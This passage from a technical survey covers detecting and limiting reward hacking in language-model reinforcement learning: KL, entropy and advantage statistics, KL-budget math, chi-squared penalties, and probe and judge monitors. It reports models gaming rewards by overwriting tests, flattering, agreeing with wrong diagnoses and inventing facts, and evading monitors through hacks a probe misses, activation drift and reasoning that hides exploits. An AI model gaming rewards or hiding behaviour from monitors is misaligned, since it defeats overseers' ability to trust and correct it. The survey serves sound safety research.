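| HP | 4.8 | 14.2 | 6.2 | 11.0 | 11.3 |

KL rose to between two and three and a half times its earlier value, which is a positive result for a developer who only wants to know when to stop. Ba and colleagues count it as a failure because KL rose for all four reward models at once, so it did not identify the one responsible.

The jump did not last. At step 300, KL was back near its value at step 100 or below it, although the images still showed hacking. A developer who checked only KL at that step would have seen nothing wrong. The figures also varied a lot between prompts: at step 300, the CLIP figure was 13.2 for one prompt and 4.9 for another. Since each training step uses different prompts, the figures could change this much between steps even if the model did not change.

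There was also no clean run for comparison, so the jump could have been an ordinary part of training. This KL is probably not the divergence between two policies that is usually logged when training a language model. That would be a single number, but this KL has a separate value for each reward model, which suggests that it compares distributions of scores.

In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) built an environment for language models in which the start of hacking is easier to locate. One language model graded each response against a written list of criteria. Another added a bonus of 0.5 if the response had an irrelevant feature, such as certain words, a blessing, self-praise or a fixed layout. The gap between the scores with and without the bonus measures how much the policy has gained from the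 feature. Wang, Hao and colleagues dated the start of hacking to the first step at which both this gap and the share of top-scoring responses with the feature were large.

Wang, Hao and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO in eight versions of the environment, and it learned to hack in six, starting between steps 68 and 478. The model usually began exploiting a feature sooner if that feature already tended to accompany good answers. On medical questions, a friendly closing was about equally common in good and bad answers at first, and the model began exploiting it at step 68. Self-praise was more common in bad answers, and the model did not begin exploiting it until step 460. One explanation they suggest is that training first reinforces the early features along with the good answers that contain them. If so, the advantages that start an early hack come partly from legitimate success.

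They then compared ways of finding where the hacking started. Two simple monitors read three responses, including the model's reasoning, from each of 16 evenly spaced steps. One also saw the proxy scores, but both missed the hacking in three of the six runs. A language-model agent that could choose what to read, compare early steps with late ones and run its own calculations found the hacking in all six, with an average error of 20 steps.

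This is mainly evidence about detecting hacks by reading text, because none of the detectors used KL, entropy or advantages. The one monitor that saw the scores judged each step separately, so it could not look for a trend across steps. The agent's success is less impressive because every run in the comparison contained hacking, so a detector that always reported a hack would have missed none. The two versions that never led to hacking would be natural controls for testing whether the statistics reveal hacking.

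Such a test would need repeated runs of each version. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) found that the step at which hacking becomes dominant varies substantially between repeats of the same training recipe, and that the rate of hacking before training does not determine it. At a given step, some runs of the same recipe may therefore hack while others don't, which would let an experimenter compare the two groups' statistics without changing the recipe.

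Reward can look healthy for a long time while a model gets worse at its task. Verma describes a search agent whose reward climbed for 1,302 steps while its accuracy fell. Verma recommends logging every search, the documents it returned and whether the answer relied on them, because reward alone cannot show whether the agent is exploiting it.

### A hacking minority inside a normal average

Run statistics are usually averages, but hacking may affect only some of a policy's responses. In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) followed a Llama model as it learned to exploit its reward model in three tasks. A growing minority of its responses were exploits, while the rest did not shift in the same way. By the end, exploits made up 26% of responses in a flattery task, 40% in a task where long answers scored too high,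 and 42% in a coding task where the model could cheat the tests.

A large change in some responses can produce the same average as a small change in all of them. If the average log-ratio between the policy and its reference rises by 1 nat per response, every response may have moved by 1 nat, or 40% may have moved by 2.5 nats while the others stayed the same. A histogram of the same data would look very different in the two cases.

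High reward alone did not reliably identify the exploits either. Beigi and colleagues collected 500 exploits and 500 genuine responses, all with rewards above 0.85. The exploits averaged 0.89 and the genuine responses 0.91, though the averages are close partly because of that cutoff. A detector that used the reward model's internal activations separated the two groups much better, giving genuine responses an average score of 0.89 and exploits 0.21. GPT-4, given only the text, scored genuine responses at 0.78 on average and exploits at 0.34.

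However, their own plots suggest that reward may still be useful as a warning sign. Among the high-scoring responses they plotted, exploits outnumbered genuine responses by 74 to 32 for flattery, 109 to 10 for length and 303 to 2 for code. If these samples reflect how often the policy produced each kind, an unusually high score for code would be very strong evidence of cheating. It would be weaker evidence for flattery, where about 30% of high-scoring responses would be genuine.

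Developers can learn more from existing statistics by splitting them up. Microsoft's *Diagnosing instability in production-scale agent reinforcement learning* (2026) describes agents whose reward, entropy and overall KL stayed stable while problems grew in the text they wrote after using a tool. The warning sign was the 95th percentile of the absolute log-ratio per token, which rose steadily in text after tool calls but stayed level or fell elsewhere.

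Those experiments were small and concerned unstable training, which Microsoft distinguishes from reward hacking. Still, the same method might find a hack confined to one part of a response. In Wong and colleagues' environment, for example, a developer could calculate KL separately for the lines that define functions. Knowing where to look would be harder for a hack that nobody had anticipated.

### Distance from a trusted policy and hacking

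Attempts to detect hacking from changes in a policy's behaviour predate the current training methods for language models. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022), Alexander Pan, Kush Bhatia and Jacob Steinhardt trained agents on flawed proxy rewards in simulations such as traffic control. More capable agents sometimes switched abruptly to behaviour that raised the proxy reward and lowered the true one. Pan and colleagues proposed an anomaly-detection task in which a detector compares an unknown policy with a trusted one to decide whether the unknown policy is acceptable. Their baseline detectors measured the distance between the two policies' action probabilities, and no single distance measure did best on every task.

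One difficulty with this design is that a policy can also differ from a trusted one because it is better. *A gated Wordle testbed for hacking-vs-benign attribution from logs*, an online report of an experiment, examines this problem in detail. In Wordle, a player has up to six turns to guess a secret word. Green tiles mark letters in the right place, and yellow tiles mark letters that belong elsewhere in the word. The experiment used a language model with half a billion parameters and a flawed reward that valued yellow tiles above green ones. The true score rewarded solving the word quickly.

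The experimenter recorded 2,000 games by a trusted policy, then calculated how much more or less likely each game would have been under another policy. This ratio is the game's importance weight, $w$. The effective sample size measures how evenly the weights are spread over the $n$ games:

$$\text{ESS} = \frac{\left(\sum w\right)^2}{n \sum w^2}$$

A value of 0.64 means the recorded games are roughly as informative about the new policy as 1,280 of its own games would be. A value near zero means the new policy plays so differently from the recorded games that a few of them carry almost all the weight. Like KL, the measure depends on probability ratios between two policies. The table also shows how often each policy made guesses that the trusted policy would almost never make.

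| Policy | Effective sample size | Share of very unusual guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless variant | 0.64 | 5% |
| Trained on a flawed reward but not hacking | 0.48 | 2% |
| Much better player | 0.03 | 1% |
| Worse on both scores | 0.12 | 12% |
| Three hackers | 0.00 | 15–16% |

At a threshold of 0.05, chosen in advance, effective sample size flagged all three hackers. It also flagged the much better player, whose true score was about twice that of the trusted policy, but did not flag the player that had become worse. The measure was detecting distance from the trusted policy, and the better player had moved far from that policy by improving without hacking.

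For a fairer comparison, the experimenter matched one hacker with a harmless policy whose importance weights had a similar variance. The harmless policy was the variant from the table that made less random choices, and it played better than the trusted policy. The hacker's true score was 0.207, down from 0.245 for the model it started from, because it took longer over many games. Its solve rate rose from 53% to 64.5%, so anyone tracking only that rate would have seen an improvement.

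The experimenter tested six diagnostics, including effective sample size, the entropy of the importance weights and the largest weight. To count as specific to hacking, a diagnostic had to follow the estimated gap between proxy and true score clearly more closely than it followed the variance of the weights. The experimenter set this criterion in advance, and none of the six met it. Effective sample size came closest, with a correlation of 0.44 in absolute value when it needed 0.50.

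None of the six diagnostics met the criterion, but four distinguished the hacker from its harmless match, three of them perfectly. The criterion was also hard to apply, because the estimated gap relied on the same importance weights as the diagnostics, and the hacker's weights were too uneven to give reliable estimates. However, there was only one matched pair, and the harmless policy was made by reducing randomness, which changes the weights in a particular way. The diagnostics may have detected how the harmless policy was made rather than anything specific to hacking.

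The share of unusual guesses did better. It was 5% or below for every harmless policy and 15% or above for every hacker. This is the most encouraging result in the experiment, but the experimenter noticed it only after seeing the data, and the measure would fail for a hack made up of familiar guesses. All the hackers in the table exploited the same flawed reward, and they had learned by imitating a scripted player because seven attempts to produce a hacker with GRPO had failed. The study also used a single random seed, so its percentages should not be treated as thresholds for other models.

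One of the failed attempts shows another kind of false alarm. Between groups 60 and 80 of training, the policy's games lengthened to the full six turns as it collected yellow tiles, and its training reward rose. By group 100, its games averaged fewer than four turns, and the final policy did not count as a hacker. An alarm at group 80 would have been accurate for the policy at that point but not for the final policy.

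### A combined alarm that gave early warning

The best evidence that entropy can help detect an exploited reward comes from *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026). It studied language-model agents that did tasks in ALFWorld, a text-based household simulation, and also earned reward for accurate predictions. Some agents collapsed into a narrow routine and stopped completing their tasks. The entropy of the places visited was 0.09 for a collapsed agent and 0.91 for a healthy one of the same size.

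The alarm went off once the policy's entropy had declined, its prediction score had reached 0.95, and its episodes had reached at least 95% of the maximum length, each at some point in the run. The researchers set these thresholds using four collapsed runs, then tested the rule unchanged on other runs. It caught all three new collapses caused by the prediction reward, going off 73, 53 and 13 steps before success on the real tasks fell to 6.5% or less and stayed there.

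Entropy alone would have been a poor alarm, because it also dipped in healthy runs. The other two conditions provide much of the evidence, because an agent that predicts almost perfectly but uses nearly all its time without finishing is probably earning reward for the wrong thing. Miao and colleagues also got useful warnings from a more specialized statistic, the share of outliers in their reward model's latent space.

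Three detections are too few to estimate how often the combined rule would miss a collapse. The rule also relies on knowing roughly what the exploit looks like. An agent that collected the prediction reward in short episodes would never meet the rule's length condition, however far its entropy fell.

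## How much hacking fits within a KL limit

A developer who wants to catch hacking with a KL limit needs to know how much KL hacking requires. The rates of hacking before and after training determine the minimum. This minimum is small for a model that hacks occasionally, and smaller still if the reference policy already hacked sometimes.

### The least KL a hack can cost

Let $p_0$ be the share of the reference policy's responses that are hacks, and $p_1$ the share after training. Suppose training changes nothing else, so that every hack becomes more likely by the same factor and every other response less likely by the same factor. The KL divergence per response is then

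$$p_1 \ln\frac{p_1}{p_0} + (1-p_1)\ln\frac{1-p_1}{1-p_0}$$

Any other way of reaching the same hacking rate requires at least as much KL divergence, because the full divergence is this expression plus nonnegative terms for changes in the relative probabilities among the hacks and among the other responses.

In the Qwen3-4B coding environment, 0.09% of responses were hacks or attempted hacks before training, and about 79% were successful hacks afterwards. For this change, the formula gives a minimum of 5.0 nats per response, or 0.01 nats per token if a response has 500 tokens. Counting attempted hacks after training as well raises the final rate to 93% and the minimum to 6.3 nats per response. The next table gives the minimum in nats per response for other rates.

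| Hacking rate after training | Starting from 0.09% | Starting from 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.15 | 0.04 |
| 20% | 0.90 | 0.43 |
| 79% | 5.0 | 3.1 |
| 100% | 7.0 | 4.6 |

A policy that hacks in 5% of its responses hacks about 55 times as often as the original model, but it can add as little as 0.0003 nats per token to the KL on the dashboard.

### Compared with ordinary training

Best-of-n sampling, in which a developer samples $n$ responses and keeps the one with the highest reward, gives a sense of scale. Its KL is $\ln n - (n-1)/n$. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) used best-of-n with 1,000 samples, which is about 6 nats, and with 60,000, about 10 nats. The 5.0 nats of the coding hack correspond to choosing the best of roughly 400 responses. Hacking 5% of the time takes less KL than choosing the better of two responses, which is 0.19 nats.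 The paper also found that reinforcement learning uses far more KL than best-of-n for the same amount of optimization, so an honest run could easily use more than 5 nats.

Their study is the origin of much of the thinking about KL budgets. A large reward model played the part of human judgment, and they trained smaller reward models on its labels to serve as proxies. As reinforcement learning raised the proxy reward, the true reward first rose and then fell, following

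$$R(d) = d\,(a - b\ln d), \qquad d = \sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})}$$

The peak is at $\ln d = a/b - 1$. Since $b$ changed with the size of the proxy reward model, a KL limit that suited one size would have been too loose or too tight for another.

Gao and colleagues then added a KL penalty. At any given KL, the penalty raised the proxy reward but left the true reward unchanged, so its effect on true reward was like that of early stopping. A penalty that favoured exploits that raised KL only slightly would produce this pattern, because the policy would gain more proxy reward at the same KL without gaining true reward. Gao and colleagues caution that the result may depend on their training settings. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) later fitted the same curve to methods that learn from human comparisons without a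 separate reward model. There, models with a tighter KL limit relied more on simple features such as length.

Per-token KL does not separate hacking from learning either. The KL of a whole response is the expected sum of the KLs at each token (Tang and Munos, 2025, *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*). Most of a hack's KL can come from the token where the model begins to define a test function, if the reference policy would have continued in much the same way from there. But the changes from honest training are also concentrated at a few tokens. *Sparse but Critical* (2026) compared a 32-billion-parameter model before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics. The next-token probabilities barely changed at more than 83% of positions under a method without a KL penalty, and at more than 98% under a more restrictive one. If a 500-token response changed at only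 2% of its positions, a KL of 5 nats would average half a nat at each of those ten tokens. The changes were largest on average near the start of the response, and *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026) found the same in other models, so a jump in KL at the opening tokens is normal.

Harmless change can also add so much to the KL divergence that it obscures a hack's contribution. *Multi-Reward Hacking* (2026) simulated this with a normal distribution as the reference policy. The new policy shifted slightly to one side and, in 5% of cases, produced a new kind of behaviour six standard deviations away.

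| Harmless drift, in standard deviations | KL from drift alone | KL with the new behaviour | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.043 | 0.745 | 1,614% |
| 0.5 | 0.120 | 0.819 | 583% |
| 1.0 | 0.477 | 1.161 | 143% |
| 2.0 | 2.000 | 2.624 | 31% |

The new behaviour adds roughly the same amount of KL in every row. With 2,048 samples, even the increase in the last row was far larger than sampling noise. But measuring the increase requires knowing what the KL would have been without the new behaviour, and a developer watching a single run does not know that.

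### Hacking under a hard limit

Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) tested a strict KL limit in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*. They trained an agent to play a teacher in a text conversation. The base version of Mixtral, an open language model, served as both the student and the reference policy. The reward was how positive the student's replies sounded to an automatic classifier. They first tried an ordinary per-token KL penalty but could not find a workable weight. Either the agent found a rewarding strategy and the penalty became negligible, or the penalty was so strong that the agent never learned. They therefore built a policy whose total KL from the reference policy could not exceed a fixed limit, set at 10 or 20 nats for a 256-token conversation.

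The agent, which played the teacher, learned to say nothing, because its silence tended to make the student silent too, and an empty student reply counted as neutral and earned a reward of 0.5. Most of the KL came from the first few turns, when silence was still unlikely under the reference policy. After that, the reference policy gave continued silence a high probability, so staying silent added almost no KL. With a limit of 20 nats, the agent could also switch from double to single line spacing, which fitted more rewarded replies into the conversation. The 10-nat limit was too tight for that switch, and the 10-nat agent was also less successful at keeping the student silent. GPT-3.5 preferred the untrained model's conversations to the 10-nat agent's 85% of the time, and to the 20-nat agent's 89% of the time.

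Longer conversations with the same total KL budget had at least as large a share of empty replies, even though their KL per token was lower. Cohen and colleagues conclude that developers should think in terms of total KL, which is sound advice for any hack that takes a lot of KL to start but little to continue.

Cohen and colleagues also give a theoretical reason to expect such hacks. An ideal predictor of human behaviour can't rule out simple behaviours in unfamiliar situations, even ones that no human would choose, because it has too little data to exclude them. They prove that, after a suitable event that has never happened before, some policy achieves nearly the maximum reward with a KL divergence bounded by the length of a short program that describes the event, the reward and one further number. Training the predictor on more data raises the safe KL limit only extremely slowly. The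 theorem concerns an idealized predictor that nobody can build, and in the experiment silence was simple for reasons unrelated to its being the best strategy. The experiment does confirm that a policy can make a lasting habit of a behaviour that is improbable under the reference while staying within 10 nats. It didn't include an agent without a KL limit, so it can't show whether the limit changed which hack the agent found.

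### What a KL penalty favours

Developers more often subtract KL from the reward with a weight $\beta$, which gives the objective

$$\max_\pi \;\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

The policy that maximizes it, as *Understanding and Exploiting Anisotropy in Post-Training* (2026) states, is

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)}{Z(x)}$$

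where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to one. To see why, rewrite the objective as $\beta \ln Z(x)$ minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence of $\pi$ from $\pi^*$. The first part does not depend on the policy, and the second is smallest when $\pi$ equals $\pi^*$.

For two responses $a$ and $b$ to the same prompt, dividing one probability by the other gives

$$\frac{\pi^*(a)}{\pi^*(b)} = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(b)}\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(a)-r(b)}{\beta}\right)$$

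If two hacks earn the same reward, the exponential is 1 and they keep the ratio they had under the reference policy. If the reference policy wrote an empty test function eight times as often as one that printed results without checking them, the penalized policy will too, however strong the penalty. Among hacks with equal reward, the most common will therefore be those the reference policy was already most likely to write, and these also raise KL least.

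Common KL penalties are too weak to prevent the coding hack. *Target Policy Optimization* (2026) used a weight of 0.04 in its small GRPO experiments and 0.001 when training a language model on arithmetic, and Tang and Munos also used 0.001. At these weights, a divergence of 5 nats subtracts 0.2 or 0.005 from the reward. On a problem the model cannot solve, a hack receives 3.0 more reward than a failure. With a starting rate of 0.09%, the formula gives a hacking rate of almost 100% at either weight. Limiting it to 5% would require a weight of about 0.74. GRPO's division by the standard deviation changes these units, but the hack's advantage over a failure is still at least 2, so 0.04 remains far too small.

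A weight of 0.74 would still allow some learning. On a problem that the reference policy solves honestly in 5% of attempts, the best policy would solve it honestly 74% of the time and hack 1.3% of the time. But an honest solution that started out as rare as the hack would also be held to about 5%. The KL penalty holds back rare behaviour whether or not it is honest, and selective KL penalties try to solve this problem.

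The result also assumes that the software penalizes the intended KL divergence. Tang and Munos show that one simple implementation has no effect on average. Another, which differentiates the estimator from *DeepSeekMath*, penalizes the divergence of the reference from the policy when applied to a single choice. This reversed divergence mainly penalizes the policy for making the reference's usual choices less likely. For the move from 0.09% to 79% hacking, it is 1.6 nats instead of 5.0, and holding hacks to 5% would take a penalty weight of 2.9. Hacks with equal reward still keep their original ratio. In Tang and Munos's mathematics training, the direction made little difference because the policy stayed close to its reference.

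A more serious flaw is that the formula treats every prompt separately. It predicts mostly honest solutions on problems that the reference policy solved more often than it hacked. Yet in 14% of responses, the trained coding model both solved the problem and overwrote the tests. Hacking had earned reward on hard problems and had evidently spread to problems the model could solve without it.

### Would training without the penalty choose differently?

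Training without a penalty also starts from what the model already does, so a preference for plausible hacks does not by itself show that a penalty selected them. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) consider a reward that is either 0 or 1. Sampling from the original policy and keeping only the successes gives the lowest-KL distribution that always succeeds, and it preserves the relative probabilities of successful responses. They prove that, under certain conditions on the set of possible policies, reinforcement learning without a KL penalty converges to the successful policy closest to its starting point.

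In one experiment, Shenfeld and colleagues trained a small network to label images of digits as even or odd, and any even digit counted as a correct label for an even image. Many different policies could earn full reward, much as many different hacks can. Networks trained by reinforcement learning stayed closer to their original choice of labels than networks trained on an arbitrary set of correct ones. With language models, too, they found that methods that learn from the model's own samples reached the same performance with less KL than methods that learn from fixed examples. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) likewise attributes reinforcement learning's tendency to preserve old abilities to its use of the model's own samples, not to KL penalties.

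For hacks of equal reward, then, the penalty mostly changes how far the policy moves towards them. It matters more when their rewards differ. Without a penalty, the hack with the higher reward eventually displaces the other if training samples it often enough. A KL penalty can prevent this, but only if the penalty is strong or the difference in reward is small. With a penalty weight of 0.04, a hack that earns 0.5 more reward still overtakes one that was 250,000 times as common under the reference policy. With a weight of 0.74, it fails to overtake one that was twice as common.

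With or without a KL penalty, training also favors common hacks because they are sampled more often. A hack that occurs once in 100,000 responses might appear only once in the entire run. *What Outcome RL Buys* (2026) cites work on honest reasoning in which small sample groups missed rare successes and training reinforced responses the model was already likely to give. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the collapse onto a few outcomes to the reward objective itself, not the KL penalty, which works against it. A penalty could therefore preserve a wider variety of hacks than training without one.

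A KL penalty may also leave some hacking in place indefinitely. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) models training in which the program that grades answers sometimes marks wrong ones as right and right ones as wrong. In this analysis, the share of bad responses goes to zero or 100% without a KL penalty, depending on how reliable the program is, and settles somewhere in between with one. The penalty therefore helps if the share would otherwise have gone to 100% and hurts if it would have gone to zero. Developers may omit the penalty for reasons unrelated to hacking. *A Comedy of Estimators* (2025) cites an argument that omitting it lets the model explore more and saves memory.

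### Rare responses with enormous rewards

The coding reward is capped at 3.5, so a policy must hack often to gain much from it. If a reward has no cap, a policy might gain a great deal from hacks so rare that they barely increase KL. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows when this is possible.

They write the proxy reward $U$ as the true utility $V$ plus an error $X$. What matters is how quickly extreme errors become rare. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding $x$, written $\bar F(x)$, shrinks more slowly than any exponential:

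$$\lim_{x\to\infty} e^{tx}\,\bar F(x) = \infty \quad \text{for every } t>0$$

Their first theorem is that if the reward distribution under the reference policy is heavy-tailed, then for any target $M$ and any KL limit $\varepsilon$, another distribution exists with a mean above $M$ and a KL below $\varepsilon$. If the tails are light, a limit on KL also limits the mean, and the gain in the mean goes to zero as KL does.

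The proof of the first theorem takes all outcomes above some large value $t$ and raises their combined probability to $c/t$. Since each is worth at least $t$, the mean rises by about $c$ or more. The KL cost is approximately

$$\frac{c}{t}\,\ln\frac{c/t}{\bar F(t)}$$

With a heavy tail, $-\ln \bar F(t)$ grows more slowly than $t$, so the KL divergence required approaches zero as $t$ grows. The table compares a heavy tail with a light one, where the chances of exceeding $t$ are $t^{-3}$ and $e^{-t}$ respectively. In each row, the mean rises by about 10 or more.

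| Change | KL with the heavy tail | KL with the light tail |
|---|---|---|
| Values above 1,000 in 1% of responses | 0.15 | 9.9 |
| Values above 100,000 in 0.01% of responses | 0.0024 | 10.0 |

Kwa and colleagues extend the theorem to language models, where a response is a chain of tokens and the reward depends only on the finished text. If the error is heavy-tailed and true utility is not, some policies get unlimited proxy reward with almost no KL divergence from the original model, yet are no more useful than it. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart. Under another theorem, if error and utility are independent and both light-tailed, and utility has no upper limit, weakening the KL penalty makes the true utility of the best policy grow without bound.

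To see which case applies, they examined two open reward models. They scored 30,000 random strings with each, and 16,000 texts from a Llama chat model with the larger one, Starling 7B. Most of the score distributions looked close to normal, and therefore light-tailed, but Starling's scores on random strings were ambiguous. A direct search found high-scoring strings, but the chat model was extraordinarily unlikely to write them. A policy that used the best one in 1% of its responses would have a KL of 13.35 nats and gain only about 0.02 in average reward.

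Light-tailed rewards are evidence of light-tailed errors, but not proof, and Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that error and utility are probably not independent in practice. They also point out that catastrophic policies are not the only ones that score well, so training need not find them. If the reward has a maximum, these policies can't exist. GRPO also offers some protection, because one enormous reward in a group of 16 can't produce an advantage above 3.87.

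In their view, a fixed KL limit is worse than an ordinary penalty. They describe a policy that can adjust the quality of its honest responses, how often it hacks and how extreme its hacks are. Once KL has reached its limit, the policy can still gain proxy reward by making hacks more extreme, if it offsets the added KL by hacking less often or letting honest quality slip. When the reward is already high, letting quality slip is the better option. This argument is informal, but it implies that a KL limit changes the form of hacking as well as its amount.

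### A penalty with a bound on true reward

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, replace KL with a divergence that much more heavily penalizes behaviour the reference policy rarely showed. They consider a proxy reasonable if it correlates with the true reward on the reference policy's behaviour, and they count a trained policy as hacking if it does worse than the reference policy on the true reward. In Laidlaw's talk *A New Definition & Improved Mitigation for Reward Hacking*, the reference policy represents the behaviour the designer had in mind when choosing the reward.

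Let $c$ be the correlation, $J(\pi,R)$ the average true reward of policy $\pi$, $J(\pi,\tilde R)$ its average proxy reward, and $\sigma_R$ and $\sigma_{\tilde R}$ the standard deviations of the two rewards under the reference policy. Let $\mu_\pi$ be the occupancy measure, which records how often the policy takes each action in each state. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that

$$\frac{J(\pi,R)-J(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}},R)}{\sigma_R} \;\ge\; \frac{1}{c}\left(\frac{J(\pi,\tilde R)-J(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}},\tilde R)}{\sigma_{\tilde R}} - \sqrt{(1-c^2)\,\chi^2(\mu_\pi\,\|\,\mu_{\mathrm{ref}})}\right)$$

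where the chi-squared divergence $\chi^2$ is the trained policy's average of $\mu_\pi/\mu_{\mathrm{ref}} - 1$. KL averages the logarithm of the same ratio, so it grows far more slowly when the policy takes up something rare.

| Change | KL | Chi-squared |
|---|---|---|
| Hacks rise from 0.09% to 5% | 0.15 | 2.7 |
| Hacks rise from 0.09% to 79% | 5.0 | 690 |
| Honest solutions rise from 20% to 80% | 0.83 | 2.25 |

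The modest amount of hacking in the top row is a much smaller change than the honest improvement in the bottom row when measured by KL, but a slightly larger one when measured by chi-squared. In the heavy-tailed example above, moving from the first row of the table to the second cuts the KL to almost nothing but raises chi-squared from 100,000 to 10 million. A limit on chi-squared limits the average error, as long as the error has a finite variance under the reference policy.

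Suppose the reference policy solves 20% of coding problems honestly and hacks 0.09%, and the proxy reward scores both as 1. The correlation between proxy and true reward is then 0.997. If training raises honest solutions to 60% and hacks to 5%, the bound guarantees that at least 59% of solutions are honest. If honest solutions instead fall to 14% and hacks rise to 79%, the bound guarantees only 14%, so it correctly does not guarantee improvement over the initial 20%.

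Those figures depend on sorting responses into honest solutions, hacks and failures, which requires a way to recognize hacks. A developer who can't recognize them would have to compute chi-squared over whole responses, and harmless changes in wording would increase it and weaken the guarantee. The developer also needs an estimate of the correlation, which could come from running reliable tests on the reference policy's responses.

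Penalizing changes in states as well as actions matters mainly for tasks with many steps. In a simulation of insulin treatment, a policy gave slightly less insulin at each step than the reference policy. Each action stayed close to the reference, but the patient's glucose moved far outside the healthy range. Training with an ordinary KL penalty on actions gave a true reward of −73.4 (in thousands), no better than the reference policy's −72.6. A chi-squared penalty on states and actions gave −47.6.

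For a chatbot that writes a single response, penalizing states is equivalent to penalizing actions, so the penalties differ only in the choice of divergence. In Laidlaw and colleagues' chatbot experiment, a larger reward model served as the true reward. The reference policy scored 16.37, and training scored 16.81 with the KL penalty, 16.94 with the chi-squared penalty and 9.16 with no penalty. Both penalties prevented the collapse, and the gap between them was smaller than the variation between KL runs. The reported scores use the best penalty weight for each method, judged by the true reward, which a developer would not have in practice. Still, penalizing distance from the reference policy clearly reduced hacking by an independent measure, though that measure was itself a model.

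### When the starting model is more conservative

In *Pessimism's Paradox*, Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) report that keeping a model closer to its reference before reinforcement learning led to more hacking once reinforcement learning began. They first trained Qwen3-14B with direct preference optimization (DPO), which learns from pairs of better and worse responses without a separate reward model. They made three versions with different values of $\beta$, the setting that controls how strongly DPO holds the model to its reference. They then trained each version further against the average score of three small reward models, and used accuracy on grade-school mathematics as the true reward.

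They measured hacking as the total amount by which the proxy reward exceeded the true reward, with each divided by its starting value. The total was 31.1 for the least conservative version, 43.0 for the middle one and 145.8 for the most conservative. They attribute the increase to conservative training narrowing the model's responses to a range where the reward models disagree more, which leaves errors for later training to exploit.

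The evidence for this is weak. Sahoo and colleagues report no repeated runs, and three results would fall in this order by chance one time in six. The second-stage penalty also grew with $\beta$, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of a conservative start from that of a stronger penalty later. By their measure, the proxy reward was below the true reward for most of training, and the total excludes those periods. In the least conservative run the difference fell as low as −3 million, which suggests that dividing by a starting value near zero distorted the scale.

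Their explanation of the mechanism is also weak. All three starting models had almost the same entropy (0.81 to 0.82), and the most conservative one gained a little entropy during later training. Their proof that a larger $\beta$ lowers entropy actually shows that entropy rises or stays the same.

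## What happened when detectors were put into the reward

To test the pessimists' prediction directly, researchers would have to put an alarm based on KL, entropy or advantages into the reward, then count hacks using labels that do not depend on the alarm. No one seems to have published such an experiment. Miao and colleagues came close with energy loss and latent distance, but they labelled only the kinds of hack they had described in advance. Most of the evidence on penalties therefore comes from monitors.

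Ordinary KL penalties provide a little direct evidence, although neither study here used KL to detect hacking. Every run by Wong and colleagues included a KL penalty with a weight of 0.001, and all ten unmonitored runs on the standard coding problems still ended in hacking. Golechha, Black and Bloom, of the UK AI Security Institute, compared one run with a KL penalty to one without. They told the model about flaws in a coding environment and asked it not to exploit them, but it learned to exploit them in both runs. The model's written reasoning matched its actions only in the run without the penalty.

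One possible explanation is that the KL penalty applied to the reasoning as well as the code. If the reference policy rarely wrote about exploiting a test, doing so would raise KL, and the policy could avoid this increase by leaving the exploit out of its reasoning. Removing the penalty from the reasoning should then make it faithful again, but a commenter on the post by Golechha and colleagues points out that this did not always happen. Two runs are also too few to show that the penalty caused the difference. If it did, a penalty on a run statistic can make a text monitor less reliable without stopping the hacking.

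### Penalties in three environments

Wong and colleagues ran each of their settings with ten random seeds. Besides the coding environment, they built two others for Qwen3-4B. In one, the model answers medical questions in which the patient suggests a diagnosis that is wrong half the time. An answer consistent with a physician's earns 1.0, and a wrong answer that agrees with the patient earns 0.5, so the model can hack by agreeing with the patient's mistakes. In the other, the model writes a short biography of a famous person, and the reward counts the number of facts twice as much as their accuracy. Unmonitored training raised the detail score from 0.30 to 0.96 and cut the accuracy score from 0.23 to 0.11, because the model learned to invent facts.

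The experiments used two kinds of monitor. A probe is a small classifier that reads the model's activations, and a judge is a larger language model that scores the text. For the coding environment, the probe was trained on examples of deception and flattery from other datasets, and the judge was given only a general description of reward hacking. On a test set of coding responses, the probe caught 51% of hacks with a 10% false alarm rate, and the judge caught 67% with a 3.5% false alarm rate.

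They then subtracted 3.0 from the reward whenever the monitor flagged a response. Most runs still ended in hacking, which they defined as producing more hacks than correct solutions, or as a collapse in which correct solutions fell below half the original rate. They also tested how well the trained models programmed with the loophole closed. Models trained with the judge did slightly better than before training, and those trained with the probe did slightly worse. Both did much worse than models trained without the loophole.

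To find out how the probe failed, Wong and colleagues fed the same responses to the trained model and the original model and compared the probe's scores. A lower score on the trained model's activations means the activations have shifted, which they call representation drift. In every run with a probe penalty, the model first adopted hacks that the probe already tended to miss. Its activations shifted only after hacking had become common. The average drift was −0.24, with probe scores ranging from 0 to 1.

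The order matters because the model needed no new skill to produce the early failures. Training reinforced the hacks that escaped the penalty, as in the selection argument, and the probe had missed hacks of that kind from the beginning. Someone who examined only the final model would find both the probe's misses and the drift, and might attribute all the hacking to the drift.

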